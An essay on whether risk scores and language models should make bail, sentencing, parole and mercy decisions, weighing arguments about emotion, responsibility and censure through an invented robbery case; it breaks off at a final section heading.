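# Automated decisions in criminal justice: emotion, advocacy and interpretation

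## Which decisions are in question and which systems could make them

Automated decision systems in criminal justice are programs that make decisions about people accused or convicted of crimes, or that give a score or recommendation to the official who decides. Some of those in use today go back to the 1990s and are essentially questionnaires whose answers are added up to produce a score. Others are language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can read and write prose.

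Judges and parole boards hear pleas, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments, interpret vague words in statutes, and often have to predict what someone will do years later. Some writers hold that machines lack the abilities this work needs. Others say that only a person may judge a person, however capable the machine. Opponents of both views think automated judgment would be fairer than what defendants get now. A large middle group would have machines advise and humans decide.

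### One robbery, from arrest to parole

In an invented case, a man of 22 points a pistol at a shop cashier and leaves with the money from the till. The police arrest him within the week. He says he is sorry, and the pistol turns out to have no firing pin.

A judge must first decide whether to grant a defendant bail, which means releasing him until his case is over. This is mostly a forecast of whether he will return to court and whether he will commit a crime in the meantime. His lawyer might point out that he lives with his mother and has a job, while the prosecutor might point out that he had a gun. The legal test is usually a vague phrase such as "substantial risk" or "danger to the community", so the judge must also decide how much risk is substantial. Bail hearings can be over in minutes, and alarm at the crime or dislike of the defendant's manner can easily influence such a quick decision.

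The verdict concerns whether the defendant committed the act and meant to, so his likely future should not affect it. Common-law courts keep most of a defendant's earlier record from the jury, partly because jurors might otherwise convict him for the sort of man he seems to be. Judges also tell jurors to put sympathy aside. Advocacy matters more at trial than anywhere else, because the lawyers choose the witnesses, cross-examine the other side's and offer rival accounts of what happened. Jurors also do some interpreting, at least of "reasonable doubt".

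Suppose a robber pleads guilty, as most convicted defendants in the United States do, so no jury hears his case. *Governing adjudication with AI* (Choi and Oh, 2026), a review of Korean research on predicting judgments by computer, separates three tasks that a single "verdict" can combine: deciding guilt, deciding which legal provision applies, and setting the sentence. The robber has conceded only guilt. If the sentencing law adds five years for using a "firearm" in a robbery, his lawyer may argue that a pistol with no firing pin is not a firearm. The prosecutor may reply that the legislature wanted to punish the terror a gun causes, and that the cashier could not have known the pistol didn't work.

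At the sentencing hearing, the cashier reads a victim impact statement, an account to the court of the harm the crime did. She says she sleeps badly and has given up the job. The robber apologises to her across the room. His lawyer presents mitigation, the facts about the offence or the offender that the law accepts as reasons for a lighter sentence. In this case they are his age, his plea, his clean record and the apology. The judge has to decide whether the apology is sincere, how much it should count if it is, what "firearm" means, and whether this man is likely to do it again.

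Nine years later he is 31 and asks a parole board to release him before his full term ends. The forecast now matters most, but the evidence for it has changed. The board has his prison record and can question him about whether he understands what he did. The cashier may speak again. In many places he has no lawyer at the hearing, so he argues for himself. The legal test is still open-ended. In New York, for example, parole depends on whether release is compatible with "the welfare of society".

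### What punishment is for, and why judges have a choice

Legal systems commonly give four reasons for punishing offenders. Desert means that the sentence should match the seriousness of the crime and the offender's blame for it. Deterrence means discouraging the offender and others from committing crimes. Protection means keeping the offender where he cannot harm the public, and rehabilitation means changing him so that he no longer wants to commit crimes.

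These aims conflict, as the robber's age shows. Young men commit robbery far more often than older men, so a judge who cares about protection has a reason to hold him longer. But most people would blame a man of 22 somewhat less than a man of 45 for the same crime, which gives a judge who cares about desert a reason to shorten the sentence. No further facts would settle which reason should prevail. If the town has had a run of shop robberies, a harsh sentence might deter others, but the robber would then serve extra years for what strangers may do. Rehabilitation may favour a short sentence that lets him keep his job and family, or a longer one that includes a training course.

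His apology is just as hard to weigh. It is evidence about whether he can change, but it does nothing to deter crime, and desert theorists disagree about whether regret after an offence can lessen blame for it.

Legislatures have mostly not specified how to weigh these aims against each other. England's sentencing statute lists them, adds reparation to victims, and does not rank them. Many legislatures fix penalties in advance for some crimes, as with the five extra years for a firearm. For the rest, they leave judges discretion, the freedom to choose among several lawful outcomes, because nobody can list beforehand every combination of age, motive, injury and regret that will come before a court. The drawback is that two judges may lawfully give the same man different sentences.

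The legislature did not specify how much weight each sentencing factor should get. For software to set sentences, someone must either write down those weights or let the software learn them from past sentences, along with any faults in those sentences.

### Scores, trained models and language models

The simplest system is the points-based risk score. It is a type of risk assessment instrument, a formula that turns facts about a person into an estimated chance of rearrest, reconviction or missing court. A hypothetical scorecard might give the robber two points for being under 23, one for a violent charge, and none for earlier convictions because he has none. Someone adds the points and looks up the total in a table to find the estimate.

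*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on these instruments, found that most of those now in use rely on old statistical techniques of about this complexity. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use before trial, scores nine factors. Its designers appear to have derived the points from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how each factor changes the odds of an outcome. If a factor doubles the odds, its odds ratio is 2, and the designers rounded these ratios to whole numbers so that a clerk could add them. (Strictly, the regression adds the logarithms of the ratios, so the points only roughly approximate it.) The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), one of the most widely used instruments for sentencing and probation, grew out of clinical psychology, and its designers chose the form of the calculation based on earlier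 research. COMPAS is a commercial product whose maker publishes little about it, but outsiders who tried to reconstruct it arrived at something close to a weighted sum.

A statistical model trained on past cases does the same job with less human design. Programmers supply thousands of old cases, each with the recorded facts and the known outcome. The computer tries many versions of the formula and keeps the one with the smallest prediction error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one such model in use for assessing the risk of crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. It is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree is a chain of simple questions about the prisoner, built on a different random portion of the old cases.

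The scorecard and the trained model both produce a number, and a person must decide how to interpret it before a court can use it, for example whether a 35% chance of reoffending counts as high risk. If the threshold is low, officials will lock up more people who would not have reoffended, and if it is high, they will release more people who go on to offend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly treat the choice of threshold as a value judgment that cannot be derived from the data.

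They also use simple notation to compare such a system with a judge. X is the recorded facts, such as age, charges, criminal history and perhaps employment. The machine's prediction is f(X), where f is whatever formula the designers chose or the computer derived. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε). U is what the judge notices that isn't in the data, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's irrelevant mannerisms. Much of the dispute over automation is about whether the benefit of the judge's extra information outweighs the errors caused by noise.

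In the framework, deciding is a further step after predicting, because a judge may also weigh deterrence and retribution. The robber's 35% risk score is relevant to protection, and slightly to rehabilitation, but not to what he deserves. Even a perfect risk score would therefore leave most of the questions at the sentencing hearing unresolved, including the meaning of "firearm".

Language models differ in this respect because they take in prose and produce prose. Developers train them to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and then train them further to follow instructions. A court could give a model the whole file (the transcript, the cashier's statement, the apology, both arguments about the firing pin) and get back a summary, a draft judgment, or a proposed sentence with reasons. The model can therefore be given anything in U that somebody has written down,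 and much of ε.

A legal opinion is harder to check than a prediction. Researchers can score a prediction that a defendant will miss his court date against whether he did, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that no comparable benchmark exists for the legal correctness of an opinion.

### What courts use in 2026

Risk scores are an established part of American bail, sentencing and parole decisions. Language models arrived more recently, and the best figures on them come from a December 2025 survey of US federal judges. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, drew a random sample of 502 judges from a population of 1,738 and received 112 replies.

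| How often the judge uses any AI tool at work | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Weekly or daily | 22.4% |
| Monthly | 19.6% |
| Rarely | 19.6% |
| Never | 38.4% |

Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by document review, at 15.5%. Judges preferred products built for lawyers, such as Westlaw's AI research tools, to general ones such as ChatGPT. One in five formally prohibited AI in their chambers, and about one in four had no official policy.

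The survey has limits. Fewer than a quarter of the judges replied, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been the most likely to respond. Thirty-one of the 112 respondents sit in bankruptcy courts, which don't try criminal cases. The survey also left out state courts, where Americans face most criminal charges, and is already a year old. It still supports the modest claim that by the end of 2025 many federal judges had tried these tools and a minority used them routinely, mainly to find and read material.

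The National Center for State Courts, a research and support body for American courts, questioned judges it had identified as early adopters. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that some of them use generative AI to summarise long filings or draft written work.

Defendants may never learn that a judge used AI. In Brazil, where judges' use of AI has risen steeply, only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose when they use it, according to official data that Motta (2026) reported on 2 December in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*. In an April 2026 lecture, Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubted that AI would displace judges. He thought it more likely that they would rely on it without always saying so, according to the law school's summary, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

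A few court systems have built the tools into their own procedure. Yicai (2026) reported in *AI Takes Part in More Than 600,000 Shenzhen Cases* that courts in Shenzhen, in southern China, began using an AI-assisted trial system in June 2024 and had used it in more than 600,000 cases two years later. According to Al-Ittihad (2026), in *Abu Dhabi Judiciary Begins Live Operation of the First Phase of the Judicial AI Platform*, Abu Dhabi introduced a "Judicial Assistant" for prosecutors and criminal courts in September 2026. It analyses certain types of case, recommends decisions and drafts judgments with citations to statutes and earlier rulings. This comes much closer to sentencing the robber than anything in the American survey. South Korea's Supreme Court adopted a roadmap in December 2025 that lists sentencing and the assessment of reoffending among its tasks for AI.

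No court appears to let a machine decide guilt or sentence alone. In Shenzhen, only the judge can bear judicial responsibility. In Abu Dhabi, recommendations are not binding, and the judge or prosecutor who receives them makes the final decision. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026, commits the judges of England and Wales to AI that will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Gulf News reported in *New digital systems automate prosecutions, travel bans and enforcement procedures* that Abu Dhabi issues some orders without direct human intervention, but these orders lift travel bans and cancel arrest warrants.

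England has the nearest thing to an exception. The *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* created an "automatic online conviction" for certain minor offences, in force since November 2023. Under the procedure described in the Ministry of Justice's *Online convictions/statutory fixed fine*, a defendant who chose to plead guilty online would see the penalty, confirm, and be convicted and fined immediately, with no magistrate involved. The power could not be used until regulations listed the offences it covered. Those regulations, *The Magistrates' Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2024), were still a draft in June 2024. They covered travelling without a ticket on a train or tram, and fishing without a licence, for which the fine was to be £123.

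Even if ministers have since made those regulations, the computer could hardly be called a judge, because the defendant admits guilt and Parliament sets the penalty. When critics objected, the ministry likewise insisted that nobody would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm", as Legal Futures reported in *Computer says 'guilty'*. The scheme works because its designers chose offences with no identifiable victim and a penalty that leaves no room for argument. Even so, some lawyers, including Kent Law Society, worried that rail fare evasion was the wrong offence for it.

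## The argument that machines lack what these judgments require

England's online convictions take no account of remorse, so a passenger without a ticket pays the same fine whether or not he is sorry. The robber's sentencing hearing is largely about remorse and other matters that the online scheme leaves out. The capacity argument is that machines lack some ability that a hearing like his requires. Most of its defenders think this ability involves emotion, but they mean quite different things by that, and some of their arguments are much better than others.

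### The argument in its defenders' terms

In *Algorithms, emotions, and the fluid justice*, the Polish legal scholar Kamil Mamak draws the boldest conclusion, that criminal law based solely on algorithmic decisions cannot be just.

1. Legal rules get their strength from people's feeling that they are right, an idea he takes from the legal theorist Leon Petrażycki.
2. Those feelings change over time, so just law has to change with them.
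3. Law can change in this way only if whoever makes the decisions includes emotion in them.
4. Algorithms cannot act emotionally, "at least for now".
5. So a purely algorithmic system could not adapt, and in the long run it could not be just.

Mamak admits that human courts also have a justice problem, since similar offenders often get different sentences. His argument is about a whole legal system over many years, so an algorithm could sentence the robber justly tomorrow without contradicting it. The weakest premise is that emotion has to enter through the decision-maker, because Petrażycki's idea is about the people who live under the law. If they come to feel that five extra years for a broken pistol is cruel, the legislature can amend the statute, or engineers can retrain the system on newer sentences. Mamak does have a point about timing, because judges often soften a harsh rule case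 by case long before the legislature changes it, and a court without judges would lose that.

Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, worry more about measurement. They argue that decisions about people involve moral considerations that are hard to quantify, that algorithms favour what is easy to quantify, and that people give too much weight to whatever the algorithm computes. They conclude that automation changes the decision itself, while its supporters imagine that it makes the same decision better. Once the judge has the robber's risk score, people tend to argue about whether it is accurate and forget to ask how much it should count.

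Contini, Minissale and Bergman Blix, in *Artificial intelligence and real decisions*, describe how the moral detail gets lost. One example is a system that predicts, with 79% accuracy, whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. It learns only from published judgments, not from the hearings, the judges' deliberations or most of the case file. People or software then label passages of each judgment by procedure, circumstances, facts and relevant law, which turns an argument into data that a statistical program can process. The researchers compared such systems with deliberations in Italian criminal cases, which they studied through observation and interviews. They describe these deliberations as an "emotive-cognitive" process, in which feeling and reasoning work together as magistrates settle the facts and fit them to a legal category.

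All this is a strong objection to risk scores and similar predictors, but a weaker one to language models, which can read the cashier's statement exactly as she wrote it. Contini and colleagues extend their criticism to language models because these also work by finding statistical relationships, in this case within text. That is true of how a model arrives at an answer, but it doesn't follow that the answer will ignore the cashier's fear.

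Judges who make the capacity argument usually start from the courtroom. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *2023 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2023), Chief Justice John Roberts contrasted judging with deciding whether a tennis ball touched the line, a task cameras have taken over from officials at many tournaments. A sentence, he wrote, can depend on whether the defendant's statement to the court is sincere, and the signs of sincerity may be as slight as an unsteady voice or a moment's hesitation. He concluded that machines cannot fully replace judges. That conclusion requires people to read these signs better than machines do, but he says only that most people still trust humans more to read them. Judges may also read them badly, despite that trust.

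Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues that AI lacks a different ability, that of empathising with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies". He made the argument in a newspaper article of June 2026, reported in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He reasons that judging cannot be reduced to logic, and that a judge's impressions and emotional responses are a proper part of it. A camera that detected every tremor in the robber's voice would meet Roberts's requirement but not Sumption's. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* reports that Tania Sourdin and Richard Cornes also oppose AI judges, on the grounds that a judge without empathy would be less responsive to the emotions behind a case.

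A broader version of the argument covers all of a judge's work. Its premise is that a judge must be able to deal with people well enough to find the facts, apply the law to those facts, and justify the result. A machine that failed at any one of these tasks would not qualify as a judge. Defenders of this version think that machines fail at all of them, and that more data or computing power will not fix this.

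On fact-finding, proponents of this argument point to how emotion-recognition software works. It records a face or a voice, sorts the recording into a few preset emotions, and infers the person's state from those. Nobody can properly check the result, because only the defendant knows whether he is sorry, and he has a strong reason to say he is. On applying the law, they borrow Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it. A model might propose exactly the sentence the statute requires without regarding the statute as binding. On justification, they object that a model can write plausible reasons that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer.

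These are all real problems, but judges share at least two of them. If nobody can verify a defendant's remorse, nobody can verify that judges detect it. Judges also sometimes decide first and look for reasons afterwards. If the point about rules is right, it does separate judges from machines, but a defendant whose sentence is lawful and well argued would find it hard to say what he had lost because of that difference.

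### Feeling, recognising and weighing

"Machines lack emotion" can mean that a machine cannot feel, that it cannot recognise what someone else feels, or that it cannot give feelings their proper weight in a decision. People often confuse these claims, perhaps because a good judge tends to have all three abilities, but a person can easily have some of them without the others. A confidence trickster may recognise a widow's loneliness perfectly and feel nothing for her. A judge may be deeply moved by a robber's apology, and be right that it is sincere, but still reduce the sentence far too much because of it.

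The decisions in the robber's case differ in which of these abilities they require.

| Decision | Recognising emotion | Weighing it | Feeling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Occasionally useful | Rarely needed | Not needed |
| Verdict | Needed if a witness's honesty or the defendant's state of mind is in dispute | Mostly excluded, since jurors must put sympathy aside | Not needed |
| Sentence | Needed for the apology and the cashier's fear | Needed | Disputed |
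| Parole | Needed to tell whether his insight into the crime is genuine | Needed | Disputed |
| Mercy | Needed | Needed, with no rule to help | Strongest case for it |

Sentencing is mostly a matter of weighing considerations. The cashier describes her distress in her statement, so it is easy to recognise. It is harder to decide how much that distress should affect the sentence of a 22-year-old man with a clean record. A system could identify every emotion in the courtroom and still do harm if it added three years to a sentence because someone cried.

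The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives the best reason to think that weighing requires feeling. Solove and Matsumi quote her view that emotions involve "an awareness of value or importance". On this view, a judge's pity for the cashier includes the judgment that something bad happened to her and that it matters. Someone incapable of pity might know all the facts of the robbery and still not grasp how serious it was.

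Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at Toronto, builds an ideal of judging from Nussbaum's work. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), she uses Nussbaum's term "poetic justice" for judging that combines legal knowledge with certain human virtues. A judge with these virtues acknowledges the individuality and dignity of the people in the case, uses her emotions to understand it more fully, and uses her imagination. The argument would be that good judging needs these virtues and machines lack them, so machines cannot be good judges.

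Smuha agrees that older kinds of AI seem opposed to the ideal, but she thinks generative AI could strengthen a judge's own capacity for such judgment because it can mimic some human qualities. Presumably a model could help a judge to imagine the robbery from behind the till, or to notice a detail of the robber's upbringing on page 200 of the file. She also thinks relying on such tools could undermine the ideal, and that the effect depends on how people design and use them. She recommends "frictional" systems, which I take to mean tools that make a judge stop and think. So one can accept nearly everything Nussbaum says about emotion without concluding that AI has no place in judging.

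I doubt that Nussbaum's account shows that every good decision needs a feeling behind it. A tired judge may feel very little by her third robbery hearing of the afternoon. If she reads the statement carefully and gives it the weight she would have given it that morning, nobody would call her sentence defective. She has felt pity before, and probably learned from it what such a statement means. It is still an open question whether a machine could learn this another way, such as from the enormous amount people have written about fear and loss.

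### Mercy

Of all judicial decisions, mercy should be the most likely to require feeling. Gray (2024), in *Mercy in Context*, reports that writers on the subject generally use the word to mean leniency toward someone who is to blame, out of concern for that person. A judge who takes a year off a robber's sentence for a guilty plea is applying the law, which is mitigation rather than mercy.

Gray illustrates the difference with a case adapted from the philosopher Antony Duff. Fred discovers that his lifelong friend George has been embezzling from their business. He storms round to George's house and finds him in tears because his husband has just died in an accident. Duff thinks it would be "grotesque" for Fred to go on about the money, and that there is a strong case for Fred to let the matter go entirely. If the state prosecutes George, however, his loss has no legal relevance. It doesn't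 excuse the theft, make him unfit for trial or count as a ground for a lower sentence, so he can only ask for mercy.

Writing mercy into a rule would turn it into an entitlement. If the legislature took six months off the sentence of any thief whose spouse had recently died, George would be entitled to the reduction, and the judge would be obeying a statute. A defendant whose misfortune wasn't on the list would still have to ask for mercy. Nussbaum compares mercy to the Greek idea of *epieikeia*, a sensitivity to all the particulars of a person and a situation, together with an inclination toward leniency. A rule can cover only a few particulars, chosen in advance. It also has to treat like cases alike, whereas a judge showing mercy, as Gray describes it, regards no two cases as alike.

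Critics of mercy object to that. Gray gives the example of a woman convicted of premeditated murder, for which the law requires fifty years. Her lawyer asks for less because she once won a medal for bravery. The legal scholar Dan Markel would say that a reduction gives her less than she deserves, treats other murderers unequally, overrides what voters decided through their legislature and lowers the moral standing of the victim. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy went further and called mercy "a vice". If they are right, a machine's inability to show mercy is an advantage over human judges.

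Anyone who uses mercy to support the capacity argument must first show that courts should grant it. Menashe (2021), in *Should We Be Merciful to the Merciless*, argues that they should, and that mercy is a separate consideration from justice and from fitting a sentence to the individual. He also recognises a weaker kind of mercy, a state of mind in the judge during deliberation. That kind would be harder for a machine to supply. A system can produce a reduced sentence, but that is not enough if the law also requires a certain state of mind.

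Dagan and Baron are more optimistic. In *The Compassionate Computer* (2023), they distinguish two concepts of mercy and match them to two kinds of algorithm. "Justice mercy" corrects a punishment that would otherwise be disproportionate, for instance because the offender would suffer unusually badly in prison. To the extent that this is a calculation about proportionality, they think a deductive algorithm, which applies rules that people have written, can deliver it. In an invented example, a prisoner's illness makes each year in prison as hard on him as a year and a half would be for a healthy man. If he deserves six ordinary years, the program would give him four. The arithmetic is easy, but somebody would have to justify the figure of one and a half, and that is difficult.

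"Pure mercy" departs from justice and is unpredictable, so nobody can write a rule for it. Dagan and Baron think it could be incorporated mainly by an inductive algorithm, which learns patterns from examples. Given thousands of past decisions, the program might learn that judges tend to be lenient when a defendant has just lost someone close to him, even though no statute mentions it, and George might then get leniency.

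This seems to me half right. An inductive system could plausibly reproduce the mercy that judges have shown before, but if they were more lenient toward defendants who reminded them of their own sons, it would learn that too. It would also be least reliable when a misfortune is unlike anything in the records, which is where rules also fail and mercy matters most. A language model might do better in those cases because it can draw on accounts of grief in writing that has nothing to do with law, although no one could look up whether its response to a new case was right.

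The remaining objection is that none of this would be mercy. If mercy means leniency out of concern for the offender, then a program without concern can only imitate it. I think that is correct by definition, but George would go home on the same day either way. Marah Stith McLeod's *Showing Mercy Through a Presumption of Retribution* describes mercy as a sign that a society is confident enough not to demand all the punishment an offender deserves. If society is the one showing mercy, perhaps a machine could carry it out, much as a clerk processes releases under an amnesty. But McLeod also values mercy as an "empathetic human encounter", which a machine cannot provide, however good its software, because it isn't human.

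### Whether the argument depends on the date

Several of these writers limit their claims to the technology of their time. Mamak qualifies his conclusion about algorithms with "at least for now", and the most recent works he cites are from 2020. Solove and Matsumi wrote in 2024 that algorithms "do not think, and they do not feel". They tied this to the current state of the technology, but added that machines might never be ready for the emotional side of such decisions. Roberts published his report thirteen months after ChatGPT's release.

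Vos (2026), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, makes the general point. Sir Geoffrey Vos is the senior civil judge in England and Wales, and he thinks critics of language models tend to overlook how early these systems are in their development and how fast they are improving. He expects litigants to become confident in machine-made decisions once those decisions prove at least as reliable as human ones. (He still opposes imposing them on anyone who hasn't consented, which is an objection about rights and has little to do with ability.)

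This reply is stronger against some parts of the capacity argument than others. Researchers can test, and have begun to test, whether a machine can recognise remorse and give it sensible weight, so a failure in 2023 is weak evidence about a model released this year. The claim that machines cannot feel is much harder to test and may well survive any number of new models. But feeling also seems to be the capacity that most of these decisions depend on least. If a system reads the robber's file, takes eight months off the sentence for the apology, and gives reasons that an experienced judge finds persuasive, the reduction isn't wrong just because the system lacks feeling.

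A defender can answer that nobody knows what "wrong" or "correct" would mean here. Solove and Matsumi point out that the question of guilt can have a correct answer, while the length of a sentence depends on one's theory of punishment. With no correct answer to check against, the obvious test of a machine's weighing is to compare it with what good judges do, and their sense of proportion comes partly from having felt afraid, ashamed and sorry themselves. The machine would then be judged by a standard that only people with feelings could have set. If it replaced those people, nobody would be left to update the standard, which brings back Mamak's worry about law that cannot change. I think this is the best answer available. It supports keeping a good number of human judges at work, but it falls well short of showing that a machine could not decide the robber's case.

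Peter Quinlan, the Chief Justice of Western Australia, makes an objection that would hold however well AI performed. Neilson (2026), in *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night*, reports a lecture in which Quinlan described his fear that AI might one day produce outcomes as learned as those of human judges, and fairer. Even then, he argued, qualia (philosophers' term for what an experience is like from the inside) would be missing. Law grew out of human experience, and he fears that it will become inhumane if courts separate its results from that experience. A conscious machine wouldn't solve the problem, because its experience still would not be human.

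Quinlan, for example, had asked Claude to rewrite a Victorian poem about mortality as a song in the style of Nick Cave, the Australian singer. Claude worked in the death of Cave's son. Quinlan said this would have bordered on offensive if Claude were not a computer program, because it was appropriating a man's tragedy with no sense of what tragedy feels like. But the example counts against the capacity argument as much as for it. Claude had picked out, unprompted, the event in Cave's life most relevant to the poem's subject, which is close to what Roberts and Sumption doubt a machine can do. Quinlan's objection is to the speaker, which has never lost anyone, and it would apply equally to a machine that sentenced offenders better than any judge.

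## The argument that only a person may judge a person

Lawyers and philosophers have developed several objections like Quinlan's, all concluding that a machine has no right to judge a person, however able it is. This is the standing argument, and it draws on a familiar distinction between being right and being entitled to act. A stranger on a bus may know what punishment a badly behaved child deserves, but it isn't his place to give it. A retired judge may know better than anyone what sentence the robber should get, but any sentence she passed would have no force.

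Her sentence has no force because no law authorises it, but a legislature could easily authorise a machine to pass sentence. Defenders of the standing argument therefore have to show that the legislature would be wrong to do so even if the machine never made a mistake, and they give different reasons for this.

### A judge who could be in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judges with a principle about democracy that they call role-reversibility. They do not rely on the usual defence, that human judges catch errors machines miss, which they find plausible for now but expect to "wear thin" as technology improves.

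1. In a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be exposed to the same kind of decision themselves.
2. Nobody can prosecute or imprison a machine.
3. So a machine should not convict or sentence people.

Their main example is the jury. If the robber had pleaded not guilty, twelve people would have decided his case and gone home, and any of them might be a defendant the following year. A juror can look at him and think "there but for the grace of God go I", which on this view makes the verdict a form of self-rule. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson don't claim that juries arose for this reason. They would accept robot judges once the legal system has robot defendants. Their sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), adds that the duty to keep human judges would hold even if machines had better results in every respect.

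Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts the principle for human judges but doubts that it applies to machines. Role-reversibility is valuable because it serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. One is presumably to keep judges from being harsh toward people whose position they will never share. A program has no social class of its own to favour, but it may have learned other people's prejudices, which the threat of prison would not correct.

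The principle is also hard to apply to human judges. In English law only a woman can commit infanticide, so a male judge who sentences a woman for it could never be in her position, yet hardly anyone thinks he should step aside. Defenders can reply that he is at least subject to the criminal law in general. But so is every member of parliament who might vote to introduce a sentencing program, and the program could one day sentence any of them. If that isn't enough, because what matters is what a juror thinks when she looks at the defendant, then the argument is about a mental ability and becomes a version of the capacity argument.

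### Someone to answer for the sentence

Suppose two judges each give the robber four years. The first decides on the sentence after reading the file and listening to the cashier and the apology. The second always follows the recommendation of a program that is exactly as good at sentencing as the first judge. Some philosophers of punishment think the second courtroom lacks something important, even though the robber serves the same time. The second judge can explain why he trusts the program, but he can't explain why he chose four years rather than three, because he only followed its recommendation.

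These philosophers want the sentence to be somebody's own act, as a promise is, more than they want someone to blame if things go wrong. They argue that a sentence should condemn the crime on the community's behalf, that only someone who controls the sentence can condemn anyone by it, and that this person must be entitled to act for the public. On this view, a program is not such a person, and a judge who reads out the sentence it produces has given up control.

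This argument permits some automation, because the responsible person does not have to be the judge. Officials at a public agency might qualify if they designed the program, understood which offenders it would punish more severely, and were under democratic control. A secret commercial formula would fail this test, and so might a trained model whose outputs its designers cannot explain.

The strongest objection is that legislatures fix some penalties in advance. A judge who must add five years to a robber's sentence for a firearm may think the law is stupid. The five years reflect neither her reasoning nor her values, but the court has still condemned the robber. Critics also offer the analogy of a president who apologises to a group that the state has wronged and has a program calculate each victim's compensation. Using the program doesn't make the apology less sincere. I find this analogy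 less convincing, because compensation is added to an apology, whereas the length of a sentence is part of how a court condemns. A closer comparison would be an apology whose wording the program had chosen, which many people would find hollow.

Having someone who must answer for a sentence matters most when the sentence is wrong. Suppose the program confuses the robber with another man of the same name and adds a year for that man's burglary. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) recounts a similar case. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she lost her chance of federal housing assistance. Nobody discovered the mistake until "one conscientious human being" looked into it.

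Such a mistake can be corrected whether the original judge was a person or a machine. An appeal court can reduce the robber's sentence, and the state can pay him for any extra time he has served. Machines have an advantage, because engineers who find the fault can search for every other prisoner it affected.

Blame is harder to assign, because the programmers, the agency that kept the records, the ministry that bought the system and the judge who signed the order could all point at one another. But human courts are not very good at this either. In common-law countries, a defendant generally cannot sue a judge over a wrong sentence, and the judge may face nothing worse than criticism from the appeal court. With a machine, the robber would lose a named person who had to give reasons and whose reasons a higher court could publicly reject. That is a real loss, although a legislature could make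 up for much of it by making one official answerable for everything the program does.

### Punishment as a message

A fine of £100 and a tax of £100 cost the same, but only the fine implies that the person who pays it did something wrong. Philosophers call this kind of blame "censure". Antony Duff, who devised the story of Fred and George, puts it at the centre of his theory of punishment. He regards punishment as communication between moral agents, who can understand and act on moral reasons. On his account, the robber's fellow citizens call him to answer to them at trial. The sentence conveys how seriously they take the robbery, and it should help him see that he did wrong, repent and make amends.

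The standing argument adds a premise about machines to Duff's account. If only a moral agent can blame someone, and a machine is not a moral agent, then nothing a machine produces is censure. A smoke alarm can alert a cook to burning toast, but it can't reproach him for forgetting it. This version of the argument applies to the verdict and the sentence. It has little bearing on bail, because the defendant is presumed innocent at that stage and there is nothing to blame him for. It also matters less for parole decisions, which are mostly forecasts.

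One objection is that the state does the blaming, since the judge passes sentence in its name, and the state isn't a person either. People can already be punished without anyone having to face them. Corporate bodies do this when a medical council strikes off a doctor or a competition authority fines a trader, and a fixed penalty for speeding can arrive by post after a camera has photographed the car. England's online convictions would work in much the same way.

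These examples show that censure doesn't always need a person to deliver it, but they are weaker evidence about serious crime. People on the medical council argue about the doctor's case before they vote, and most automatic penalties carry so little blame that many drivers think of a speeding fine as a kind of tax. A defender of the censure argument can say that a human judge becomes more necessary as the accusation becomes more serious.

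Critics also point out that a conviction already condemns the offender. If a judge has told the robber to his face that he did a serious wrong, perhaps a program could work out the number of years without weakening that message. Duff's followers would answer that the number is part of the message, since four years conveys more blame than two. But a judge could adopt the program's number as her own if she understood and agreed with the reasons for it. So the censure argument gives a good reason to have a person pronounce the sentence and take responsibility for it, but a weaker reason to keep machines from calculating it.

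Human courts can lack standing too. The philosopher Tommie Shelby argues that when a state shares responsibility for the injustice behind a crime, it may lose the right to condemn the offender. He thinks such a state should present punishment only as a way to contain violence. In that case, a sentence imposed by a machine without condemnation might be more honest than one imposed by a judge who condemns the offender.

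### The judgment of a fellow citizen

The philosopher John Tasioulas argues that, apart from how good a decision is, people have reason to value being judged by a fellow human being who can take responsibility for it. He says a machine would take away reciprocity. In the robber's case, the judge can ask him to account for what he did, and he can ask her to account for the sentence. Both know from their own lives what it is to be tempted and what it would mean to lose four years. This relationship doesn't depend on whether the judge could be prosecuted, so the example of infanticide doesn't count against the argument.

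It is harder to find in a hurried bail hearing. Huq points out that a human decision-maker may rank people summarily, air their faults in public and dislike them. He thinks an impersonal machine might respect a defendant's dignity more. He also doubts that the law values personal participation as much as supporters of such participation suppose, because American defendants usually take part through a lawyer, and the Constitution mainly protects their choice of lawyer. A human decision may be no easier to understand, since a defendant with no legal training may find the court's procedure as baffling as any algorithm.

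Tasioulas could reply that bad hearings are a reason to improve hearings. A harder problem is that if the court owes the robber reciprocity, he should presumably be free to give it up, and he might do so if he thought a program would be more lenient. If he is free to give it up, the argument supports giving defendants a choice, as Vos would. To justify a ban, Tasioulas's supporters would have to show that the rest of the community also loses something when the robber chooses the machine.

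### Huq's case against a general right

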